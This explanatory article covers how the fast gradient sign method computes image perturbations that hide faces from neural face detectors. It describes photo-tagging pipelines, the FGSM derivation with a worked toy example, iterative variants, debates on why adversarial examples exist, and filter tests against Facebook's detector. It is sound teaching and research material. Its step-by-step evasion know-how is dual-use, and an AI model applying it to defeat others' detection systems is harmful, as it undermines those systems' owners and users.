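# How the fast gradient sign method fools face detectors, and why its noise becomes visible

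## What does a photo-tagging system do, and where can it be fooled?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a small change to a digital image that makes a neural network give a wrong answer about it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change added to its pixels a perturbation, or noise. A face detector is a program that locates the faces in a photo. With the right noise added, the detector reports no face in a photo where people still see one. This matters to photo-tagging services because they have to find a face before they can suggest whose it is.

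### From upload to name

Facebook's Tag Suggestions is the best-documented service of this kind, mostly because users in Illinois sued over it and the court papers describe how it worked. *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling in that case, outlines the process. When a user uploaded a photo, Facebook's software scanned it for faces, computed a set of numbers for each face it found, and compared those numbers with stored records of the user's friends. If a face matched, Facebook could suggest a tag, which is a name with a link to the friend's profile.

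The trial judge split the process into four steps: detection, alignment, representation and classification. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes a face recognition system built on the same four steps. Facebook agreed in court that the paper describes its technology, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018).

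Detection finds where each face is and draws a rectangle around it, but doesn't identify the person. The trial judge observed that it doesn't involve physical features unique to a person.

Next, the system aligns the detected face, because faces in real photos tilt, turn and vary in size. DeepFace marks six points on the face, at the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth, and uses them to rotate, scale and shift the picture into a standard position. It then locates 67 more points, fits them to a generic 3D model of a head, and warps the image so that the face points straight at the camera.

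The representation step, which most researchers call feature extraction, turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. This list was the "face signature" in the lawsuit. DeepFace produces it with a nine-layer neural network that has more than 120 million adjustable parameters. Taigman and colleagues trained the network on four million photos of more than 4,000 people. The vectors should be similar for two photos of the same person and dissimilar for photos of different people. On a standard test of whether two photos show the same person, DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time.

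The next step is matching, which the judge called "classification". For each enrolled user, Facebook stored a template, a string of numbers marking the boundary between that person's feature vectors and everybody else's. If a new vector fell inside the boundary, Facebook suggested that person's name. Facebook made each template from the user's own photos, and only after somebody had tagged that user at least once. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a common alternative, in which the service averages the feature vectors of each known person and gives a new face the name of the person with the nearest average.

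A photo-tagging system misses some faces even when almost nobody is trying to hide. Facebook estimated that its software detected 90% of the faces in photos and aligned 85% of those, so it computed feature vectors for about 76% of all faces. In 2014 it matched around 67% of detected faces to users.

Facebook no longer offers the feature. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, announced that Meta, its parent company, would stop suggesting tags and delete the templates of more than a billion people, though users could still tag friends by hand. (The company has not dropped the technology altogether: in June 2026 it removed face recognition code from its smart-glasses app a day after the magazine WIRED found it, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported.)

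Google and Apple still run similar pipelines. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, a help page for Google Photos, describes software that detects faces, computes a numerical model of each, and groups those that probably belong to the same person. The user then names the group. Apple's Photos app does much the same on the user's own device. It clusters feature vectors into a gallery of familiar people, typically overnight while the device charges, and compares new photos with that gallery.

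### Why detection is the step to attack

An attacker could target any of these steps. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016) tested ways of hiding faces from Facebook and focused on detection for two reasons. First, a recognition system can learn nothing from a face that the detector misses, and the miss arouses no suspicion because people often upload photos without faces. Second, when Facebook detected a face but could not identify it, it could show the face to the uploader's friends and ask who it was. A single answer would supply the name and give Facebook another labelled photo of the person. Facebook normally didn't ask about faces it hadn't detected.

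Google Photos similarly depended on face detection when it introduced manual face tags. NDTV reported that users could name faces the software had detected but could not tag an arbitrary part of the picture.

Attacking the detector has another advantage, which follows from the trial judge's remark. The detector's task is the same whoever is in the picture, so an attacker can hide a face without knowing anything about the templates or the other people in the gallery.

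Hiding a face from the detector does not guarantee anonymity. A Facebook user could always type in a friend's name. Google may add a photo with no visible face to a person's group because the clothes match those in another photo taken around the same time. Apple's software detects upper bodies as well as faces, and it can match people whose faces are not visible. It compares upper bodies only within one "moment", a set of photos from about the same time and place, because people change their clothes. So altering one photo in a series of twenty from the same afternoon may do very little to protect its subject. Wilber and colleagues write that Facebook needs only a few good detections to start building a model of somebody.

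Much of the published work on fooling face recognition leaves the face detectable and corrupts the identity instead. Face-Off, for example, finds the face with its own detector, perturbs it, and returns the altered photo. In one case, Google's image search identified an altered photo of Matt Damon as Leonardo DiCaprio. Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed Face-Off to leave detection intact. They argue that people who post photos want the features that rely on it, such as face enhancement. That is a reasonable argument for those users, but a service that asks friends about unrecognised faces could still ask about the face in a Face-Off photo, and Wilber and colleagues wanted to avoid that question.

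*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, lists seven tools that prevent detection and fifteen that disturb the matching of a new photo. Others corrupt the stored reference photos or the data a company uses to train its feature extractor. Three of the seven detection tools, including SocialGuard, add a perturbation directly to a digital photo, as FGSM does. The other four rely on make-up, T-shirts or a sticker for the camera lens. Because detection and matching are different steps, a success rate from the matching group is weak evidence about hiding a face from a detector.

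The same survey distinguishes targeted attacks, which make the system mistake the person for a specific other person, from untargeted attacks, which succeed if the system picks any wrong identity. A face detector doesn't identify people, so the attacker tries to make it classify the face as background.

### Inside a face detector

Apple's early face detectors used the older Viola-Jones algorithm, and the company switched to deep learning with iOS 10, according to Apple's *An On-device Deep Neural Network for Face Detection*. FGSM needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough with its input for a gradient to be useful, as a neural detector's does.

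*Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (Bose and Aarabi, 2018) works with Faster R-CNN, a widely used design with two stages. A first network moves across the image and, at each position, considers reference boxes of several sizes and shapes. From these it proposes candidate boxes, typically thousands per image, that may contain something of interest. The detector brings the contents of each candidate box to a common size, and a second network adjusts the box's edges and gives it one score for "face" and another for "background".

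Most candidate boxes contain wall, sky or shirt and score low. The detector discards every box whose face score is below a fixed value, the confidence threshold. Bose and Aarabi tested their detector on 600 unaltered, cropped photos of faces. It found 599 of the faces at a threshold of 50% and 563 at 99%. The threshold also determines how much an attacker has to lower a face's score to hide it. At a threshold of 70%, a face that scores 72% has to drop just over 2 points, while one that scores 99.9% has to drop about 30.

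Several boxes usually survive for each face, with slightly different positions and sizes. To report each face once, the detector keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This procedure is called non-maximum suppression.

"Too much" needs a measure, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

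Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is about 0.67. If the offset is 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, and the IoU drops to about 0.33. A detector that merges boxes above an IoU of 0.5 would report one face in the first case and two in the second.

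Researchers also use IoU to decide whether a detector has found a face, by comparing its box with one that a person drew. The cut-off they choose affects the result. Wilber and colleagues used a lenient cut-off of just over 10% because the reference boxes in their photo collection were much tighter than Facebook's.

With this design, an attacker can hide a face only by pushing the score of every candidate box that covers it below the threshold. If even one box stays above it, the detector still reports the face.

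### Pixels, loss and gradient

A neural network receives a photo as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). In an ordinary image file, these are whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). DeepFace's aligned face is 152 by 152 pixels, or 69,312 numbers. Bose and Aarabi resized their photos to 600 by 800 pixels, or 1.44 million numbers.

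Epsilon (ε) is the largest change that the attacker allows to any one of these numbers. With an ε of 8 steps, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Many papers divide all pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1, and then state ε on that scale:

8 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.031

Multiplying by 255 converts a value on the 0 to 1 scale back to steps. Some software uses a range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so 8 steps is about 0.063. Bose and Aarabi use both ranges in one paper, 0 to 1 in their statement of the problem and −1 to 1 in their algorithm. An ε of 0.03 is between 7 and 8 steps on the 0 to 1 scale but fewer than 4 on the −1 to 1 scale, so it is hard to judge from ε alone how visible the noise will be.

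FGSM chooses the direction of each change with the help of two quantities that also drive the training of neural networks. The loss is a number that is small when the model gives the right answer confidently and large when it is wrong. DeepFace's loss is a typical one:

L = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and the logarithm is the natural one. The same formula applies to a candidate box that contains a face, and an attacker hides the face by increasing the loss. The loss is 0.01 when the detector gives "face" a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

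The gradient lists, for each number in the photo, how fast the loss changes as that number changes. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.002, raising that value by one step would raise the loss by about 0.002. A negative entry means that lowering the value would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry and moves the corresponding value by ε in that direction.

Taigman and colleagues trained their network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to its parameters and adjusting those parameters to reduce the loss. An FGSM attacker also computes the gradient of the loss, but with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss while leaving the parameters fixed.

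That calculation requires the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the parameters and the network's design, and black-box if the attacker can see only the model's outputs. Sometimes even some of the outputs are hidden. Wilber and colleagues could retrieve the boxes that Facebook drew on their test photos but found no confidence scores. Plain FGSM is a white-box method, but Wenger and colleagues call white-box access to a face recognition system "often unrealistic in practice", and companies do keep the models behind their tagging services private. To use FGSM against such a service, an attacker therefore has to compute the gradient on their own substitute model and hope that the noise also works on the company's.

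## How does FGSM compute its noise?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* because they wanted to train networks on adversarial examples and needed to generate them quickly. FGSM computes the gradient once per image, while the existing method computed it many times to search for a very small harmful change.

### The steps

The attacker starts with a photo, its correct answer, a value for ε and a model whose parameters they have. To keep things simple, suppose the model gives one probability that the whole photo shows a face. (A real detector scores many candidate boxes, so the attacker has to combine their losses.) The attacker then takes these steps:

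1. Run the photo forward through the network to get p, the probability of "face".
2. Compute the loss for the correct answer, −log p.
3. Run backward from the loss to the pixels. This procedure, called backpropagation, works out how the loss depends on the last layer of the network, uses that result for the layer before, and continues until it reaches the photo. The result is the gradient.
4. Replace each entry with its sign: +1, −1, or 0 if the entry is exactly zero.
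5. Multiply the signs by ε to get the noise.
6. Add the noise to the photo.
7. Clip the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 255 becomes 255.

As a formula, with x for the photo, y for the correct answer and ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

The first three steps are almost the same as in ordinary training. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software, uses one extra line of code to request the gradient for the image, and three more to take the signs, add the noise and clip. The tutorial's network uses rescaled pixel values, so the code converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale before adding the noise. Otherwise ε would be in the wrong units. The rescaling doesn't affect the signs.

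Clipping weakens the noise in very bright and very dark areas. If ε is 8 and the sign is positive, a value of 253 rises by only 2, to 255.

FGSM changes nearly every number in an image. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on small colour photos made up of 3,072 numbers each. With one common type of network, the noise changed an average of 3,071.9 numbers per photo.

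### Why the sign is the best choice

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. A smooth curve looks almost straight from close up, so for small changes δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ to the n numbers in a photo:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient. The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible without changing any number by more than ε. L(x) is fixed, and each of the other terms involves a different number in the photo, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. If g₁ is positive, the best δ₁ is +ε. If g₁ is negative, the best δ₁ is −ε. The term equals ε|g₁| either way. The best perturbation is therefore

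δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximated loss by

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the same thing with Hölder's inequality, a general bound on sums of products.

FGSM moves a pixel value by the full ε even when its gradient is tiny. The limit applies to each value separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move, and even a value with a tiny gradient raises the loss slightly. In a large photo, these small contributions can add up to a large increase.

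The straight-line approximation seems reasonable over short distances. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports a test on 1,000 images from each of two standard collections. As each image was moved in a straight line toward an adversarial version of it, the network's raw score for the wrong answer changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. That test used a different attack, which makes smaller changes than FGSM usually does. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM's adversarial examples become more similar to those of a slower, multi-step attack as ε gets smaller, as one would expect if the loss is close to straight near the image.

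FGSM can still fail because raising the loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The rise may be too small, or the loss may curve away from the straight line FGSM assumes before the change reaches ε.

### A four-pixel example

Consider a toy face scorer that looks at four grey pixels and computes a weighted sum:

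score = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.4x₄

The detector converts the score to a probability with the usual formula, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), and reports a face if p is at least 0.5. For a picture with pixel values 100, 90, 50 and 90, the score is 50 − 18 + 5 − 36 = 1.0, so the face probability is 0.73.

For this model, each entry of the gradient is −(1 − p) times the pixel's weight, or about −0.27 times the weight. With ε = 1, FGSM makes these changes:

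| Pixel | Old value | Weight | Gradient of loss | Shift | New value | Effect on score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | −0.13 | −1 | 99 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 90 | −0.2 | +0.05 | +1 | 91 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −1 | 49 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 90 | −0.4 | +0.11 | +1 | 91 | −0.4 |

The score falls by 1.2, the sum of the absolute weights, to −0.2. The face probability drops to 0.45 and the scorer no longer reports a face, although no pixel has changed by more than one step out of 255.

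The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.80, an increase of 0.48 before rounding. The straight-line approximation gives an increase of only 0.32 (1.2 × 0.27), because the loss curves upward as the score falls. The signs are still the best possible ones, because the score is a weighted sum and no other set of one-step changes would lower it further.

This kind of model is called logistic regression, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for it. They trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the FGSM images, which used an ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 steps.

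The smallest ε that works on the toy scorer is easy to find. The score starts at 1.0 and falls by 1.2ε, so it reaches zero, where p is 0.5, at ε = 1.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83. An ε of 0.5 would leave the face probability at 0.60. A neural network has no such simple formula, so an attacker has to try several values of ε. They can reuse the same gradient each time and only need to run each altered photo through the network to see if it works.

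### Adding or subtracting the noise

Some papers add the noise and others subtract it. The attacker adds it when the loss is for the true answer, since the aim is to raise that loss. If the loss is for a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, the aim is to lower it, so the attacker subtracts:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, "face"))

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, "no face"))

When "face" and "no face" are the only possible answers, both formulas give the same noise. In the toy example, the loss for "no face" is −log(1 − p), and its gradient is 0.73 times the weights. Subtracting the gradient's signs changes the four pixels by −1, +1, −1 and +1, as before.

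The two versions can produce different errors when the model has many possible answers. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) worked with ImageNet, a large photo collection with many similar categories. They observed that raising the loss for the true answer could produce dull errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting errors, they instead lowered the loss for the answer the model considered least likely.

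Combining the minus sign with the true answer is a mistake because it strengthens that answer. In the toy example, it would raise the score to 2.2 and the face probability to 0.90. Bose and Aarabi print a formula with a minus sign and an ordinary class label, although they describe moving each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Using that formula with "face" as the label would make the face easier to detect.

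### Using the gradient itself

An alternative is to add a multiple of the gradient itself instead of its sign, so that the most influential pixels change the most. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, call this the fast gradient value method. They found that its noise was more concentrated and did less damage to the structure of the image than FGSM's noise, which covered almost the whole image, including the background.

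The formulas for the two methods are easy to confuse. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) leaves the sign function out of its formula for FGSM, so the printed formula describes the gradient version.

The gradient needs scaling up to be of much use. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a blog tutorial, measured gradients on small photos and found lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) between 0.000002 and 0.003, while two points in the same space of images were typically 18 to 40 apart. Adding the unscaled gradient barely changed the photos, and the attack mostly failed. In the toy example, the largest entry is 0.13 of a step, so rounding to whole pixel values would erase the noise.

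Even with scaling, the gradient version is weaker under a limit on each pixel. If the first pixel in the toy example moves by the full step, the others move in proportion to their weights, by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 of a step. The score then falls by 0.92 instead of 1.2, which leaves the face probability at 0.52, so the scorer still reports a face.

The gradient version is better if the limit is on the total length of the perturbation. FGSM's noise in the toy example has a length of 2. A perturbation of the same length in the direction of the gradient lowers the score by 1.36, but it has to move the first pixel by 1.47 steps. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the most influential pixels. Moving the first pixel down by 4 steps and leaving the rest alone lowers the score by 2.0.

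This makes the methods hard to compare fairly. AI Village found FGSM clearly more effective than the scaled gradient "with the same epsilons", but ε limited the total length of the scaled gradient's noise and the size of each number in FGSM's. For photos of 3,072 numbers, FGSM's noise was about 55 times as long (the square root of 3,072), so we would expect it to be more effective. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) avoids the problem by multiplying the length limit by the square root of the number of values.

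### Why it is fast

FGSM computes its noise with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, because backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient in a single backward pass. Without backpropagation, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and measuring the change in the loss, but this would take 1.44 million extra forward passes for a color photo of 600 by 800 pixels.

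The Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is much slower than FGSM but adds much fainter noise, because it searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. It minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one that penalises failure. A constant, c, sets the weight of the second term. The published procedure tries 20 values of c and runs 10,000 rounds of optimisation for each, or 200,000 rounds in total.

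Bose and Aarabi timed both attacks on 1,000 images with one graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. FGSM took 2.21 seconds and Carlini-Wagner took more than 6,300, at least 2,850 times as long. They don't state which model they attacked or how long a search they allowed, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The ratio is far below 200,000, which suggests that they ran a shorter search than the published one. Their own attack took 1.21 seconds, excluding training, because a network they had trained in advance produced the noise in a single forward pass.

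### The iterative attack

Between these extremes is the iterative attack, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as a simple extension of FGSM. It takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the size of each step. The clipping now keeps every number within ε of its value in the original photo, as well as between 0 and 255, so the small steps cannot add up to a larger change than FGSM's single step. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps when ε is 8.

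FGSM uses the gradient at the original photo for the entire change, while the iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step and can change direction if the loss curves. If a pixel starts at 120 and ε is 8, FGSM moves it straight to 112 or 128. The iterative attack might raise it for six steps of 1, then lower it for four because the other pixels have changed too, and finish at 122. Its noise can therefore be smaller than ε at many pixels. On the toy scorer, repeated steps would gain nothing, because the gradient's signs never change.

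On a network trained on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found the iterative attack more effective than FGSM for ε below 48. Each extra step requires roughly one more forward and backward pass. Korotkova and Katrutsa timed a similar attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), with a different limit on the noise. On a 56-layer network, ten steps of PGD took 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.15 for FGSM. On a much larger network, they took 4.04 seconds, compared with 0.51 for FGSM.

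## Why does so small a change work when random noise does not?

Suppose somebody flips a coin for every number in a photo, adding ε for heads and subtracting ε for tails. This noise is exactly as large as FGSM's, but a neural network will usually still classify the photo correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is because networks behave almost like weighted sums, in which many tiny changes can add up. The arithmetic behind this "linear explanation" has held up well, but researchers still dispute whether linearity is what makes networks vulnerable.

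### How small changes add up

Take a model that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, as the toy face scorer did with four. If the weights have an average size of m, ignoring their signs, FGSM shifts the score by

ε × m × n

because every change pushes the score in the same direction. With coin-flip noise, some changes push the score up and others push it down, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and a typical shift is about

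ε × m × √n

FGSM's shift is therefore about √n times as large as the shift from coin-flip noise. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the ratio is about 55. For a photo of 600 by 800 pixels, it is 1,200. In the larger photo, coin-flip noise would have to change each value by 1,200 steps to match an FGSM perturbation of one step, but pixel values only go up to 255.

These ratios assume the ideal case in which all the weights are the same size, and unequal weights make them smaller. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 44 and 960 for the two photos. In the toy scorer, one-step FGSM noise lowers the score by 1.2 and one-step coin-flip noise typically shifts it by 0.68, so the ratio is 1.8 instead of 2. There are 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by one step, and only the FGSM combination hides the face.

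Goodfellow and colleagues expected the damage to grow in proportion to n, the number of inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to √n. Networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing from layer to layer. FGSM's shift therefore grows only as √n, while the shift from coin-flip noise stays about the same, so the ratio between them is still √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows this way in almost all common network designs before training. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, though it weakened when they penalised large gradients.

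The ratio needs checking on real deep networks because they are not weighted sums. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, checked it using the total length of the perturbation instead of a limit on each pixel. By that measure, the ratio for a weighted sum is about √n even if the weights are unequal. They proved that the ratio is also about √n for other models if the boundary between two answers is nearly flat. For their networks trained on ImageNet photos, √n was about 400.

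Fawzi and colleagues mostly measured a case between random and fully aimed noise. They picked k of the n possible directions at random and searched for the shortest harmful perturbation that used only those. The theory predicts a length √(n/k) times that of the shortest one overall. They tested four networks on 1,000 images each, with k between a quarter and a hundredth of n, and the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs noise only about ten times as long as the shortest, so noise can be mostly random and still work if a small part of it is well aimed.

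### The first FGSM results

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates in 2014:

| Images | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Softmax classifier, a single layer of weighted sums | 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network, a deep network | 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale | 89.4% | 97.6% |
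| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 on a rescaled range | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are not comparable. A change as large as the MNIST value would be very visible in a photo, but Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits easily. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 photos so that pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation.

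The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a single photo that GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, misclassified after a change of 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is one step, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. The example is striking, but one photo doesn't give a success rate.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether training with random noise would protect a network. If random noise often pointed in harmful directions, training on it should make a network more resistant to FGSM. One maxout network was trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with random changes of any size up to ε. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

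### Random noise against Facebook's face detector

Wilber and colleagues tested how much random noise it took to hide faces from Facebook's photo-tagging service. Facebook let app developers create up to 2,000 test accounts and ran its face detector on the photos these accounts uploaded. The researchers uploaded more than 19,000 images and collected the boxes Facebook drew.

Their test set was 100 celebrity photos drawn at random from PubFig, a public collection. They altered the photos with a range of filters, each at several strengths. Facebook missed one face in the unaltered photos. Two others were counted as misses only because their reference boxes were faulty.

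For the noise filter, Wilber and colleagues drew a random number from a bell curve for each pixel, added it, and rescaled the result to fit between 0 and 255. Detection fell to about 20% only when the noise reached a standard deviation of 50 steps, which means roughly a third of the changes were larger than 50 steps. Noise that strong is plainly visible, although they rated the damage to the picture as low because people could still find the faces easily.

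These are the approximate detection rates for each filter at its strongest setting, with the researchers' own ratings of the damage:

| Filter | Faces detected | Damage to the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darkening | 94% | High |
| Blur | 37% | Medium |
| Swirl | 34% | High |
| Blur around the eyes | 30% | Low |
| Random noise | 22% | Low |
| Black bar over the eyes | 21% | Medium |
| JPEG compression | 17% | Low |
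| White bar over the eyes | 2% | Medium |
| Black "leopard spots" | 1% | High |
| Rotation | 1% | High |
| Warping | 1% | High |

Facebook found most faces even in photos darkened until they were almost entirely black and people had trouble seeing the faces. Detectors commonly correct a photo's contrast before looking for faces, which would explain this. The white bar may have worked better than the black one because it removed the dark shadows around the eyes, which help a detector find a face. The leopard spots worked when they were small and sharp and covered 40% of the face, but larger, blurrier spots left most faces detectable.

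Clothing was less reliable. In one photo collection, Facebook detected 96% of faces with sunglasses and 88% of faces with scarves. It detected 57% of faces with scarves in another collection, where the scarves usually covered the nose as well as the mouth. It also detected faces in example photos of people wearing infrared "privacy" glasses or make-up designed to defeat face detectors.

The noise result fits the idea that random changes have to be large, but it doesn't show how much smaller FGSM's changes could be, because Wilber and colleagues had no access to Facebook's model and none of their filters used a gradient. The 20% figure comes from only 100 photos, so it is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The detector they tested in 2016 is long out of date, so current detectors need their own random-noise tests.

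### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a larger image increases the original score as well as the shift. If an image has 50 times as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, both grow about 50-fold, so the attack gets no easier.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels, and on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, using a linear classifier called a support vector machine. It misclassified 2.7% of ordinary digits at both sizes. Raising that to 99% took a perturbation with a total length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel.

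Enlarging an image increases both the original score and FGSM's shift in proportion to the number of pixels, which is a good argument against the idea that more pixels always make a model easier to fool. The shift from coin-flip noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so random noise becomes even less effective while FGSM stays about as effective as before.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and add up the right. To reach the boundary between the two classes, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change of about 128 steps per pixel that anybody would see. So a linear model with thousands of inputs is not necessarily vulnerable to small changes.

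Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the images. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction with little variation barely affects accuracy on ordinary images, but it can leave each image close to the wrong side. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and forced the classifier to fit every image, the boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and faint, noisy-looking perturbations could then fool the classifier. When they let it make some mistakes, the boundary tilted by only about 3 degrees. They suspected that deep networks were vulnerable for a similar reason, because they overfit, or fit accidental details of the training images.

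Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network behaves exactly like a weighted sum within a small region of image space, and the weights change when the image crosses into another region. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds every crossing on the straight line between two images.

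The line from a photo to its FGSM version crossed many region boundaries, so the two images were not in the same region. For normally trained networks in one set of tests, this line typically had 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The ratio was 1.76 or more for a quarter of the lines and 0.99 or less for another quarter.

Many crossings would not matter if the gradient stayed about the same from one region to the next. So Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original photo with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

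They seem to have ruled out a literal straight line. But the error could come from changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the damage predicted from the gradient at the original image closely matched the actual damage. So the straight-line approximation may work reasonably well overall, even though it is wrong in detail.

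Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. One possible explanation is that the steepness of the loss matters more than its straightness, since a straight line with a gentle slope is hard to exploit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracked its vulnerability.

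These criticisms refute the claim that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to cause adversarial examples, but the √n advantage over random noise and the link between large gradients and vulnerability still hold.

### Fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that training produces steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people because those directions contain useful information. They defined a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct answer, and non-robust if a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one.

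An invented example shows how a feature can be useful to a model but invisible to people. Suppose a faint pattern shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photo up or down by one step if there is a face, and by one step the other way if there isn't. Each number also varies at random by about 20 steps, so no single number is much use and nobody would see the pattern. A model that compares all the numbers with the pattern and averages the results gets +1 for a face and −1 for no face, with a random error of only about 0.36 (20 divided by the square root of 3,072). It would be right more than 99% of the time.

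With an ε of 2 steps, an attacker can reverse the whole pattern and make the model wrong more than 99% of the time. Coin-flip noise of the same size would typically move the average by only 0.04. (Neighbouring pixels in real photos don't vary independently, so real patterns would not be this easy to pick up.)

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10. They perturbed each training photo slightly so that a network mistook it for another category, then labelled it as that category. A photo of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these photos, and it classified unaltered photos with good accuracy. What it learned from the perturbations must therefore apply to real photos too, which is strong evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation.

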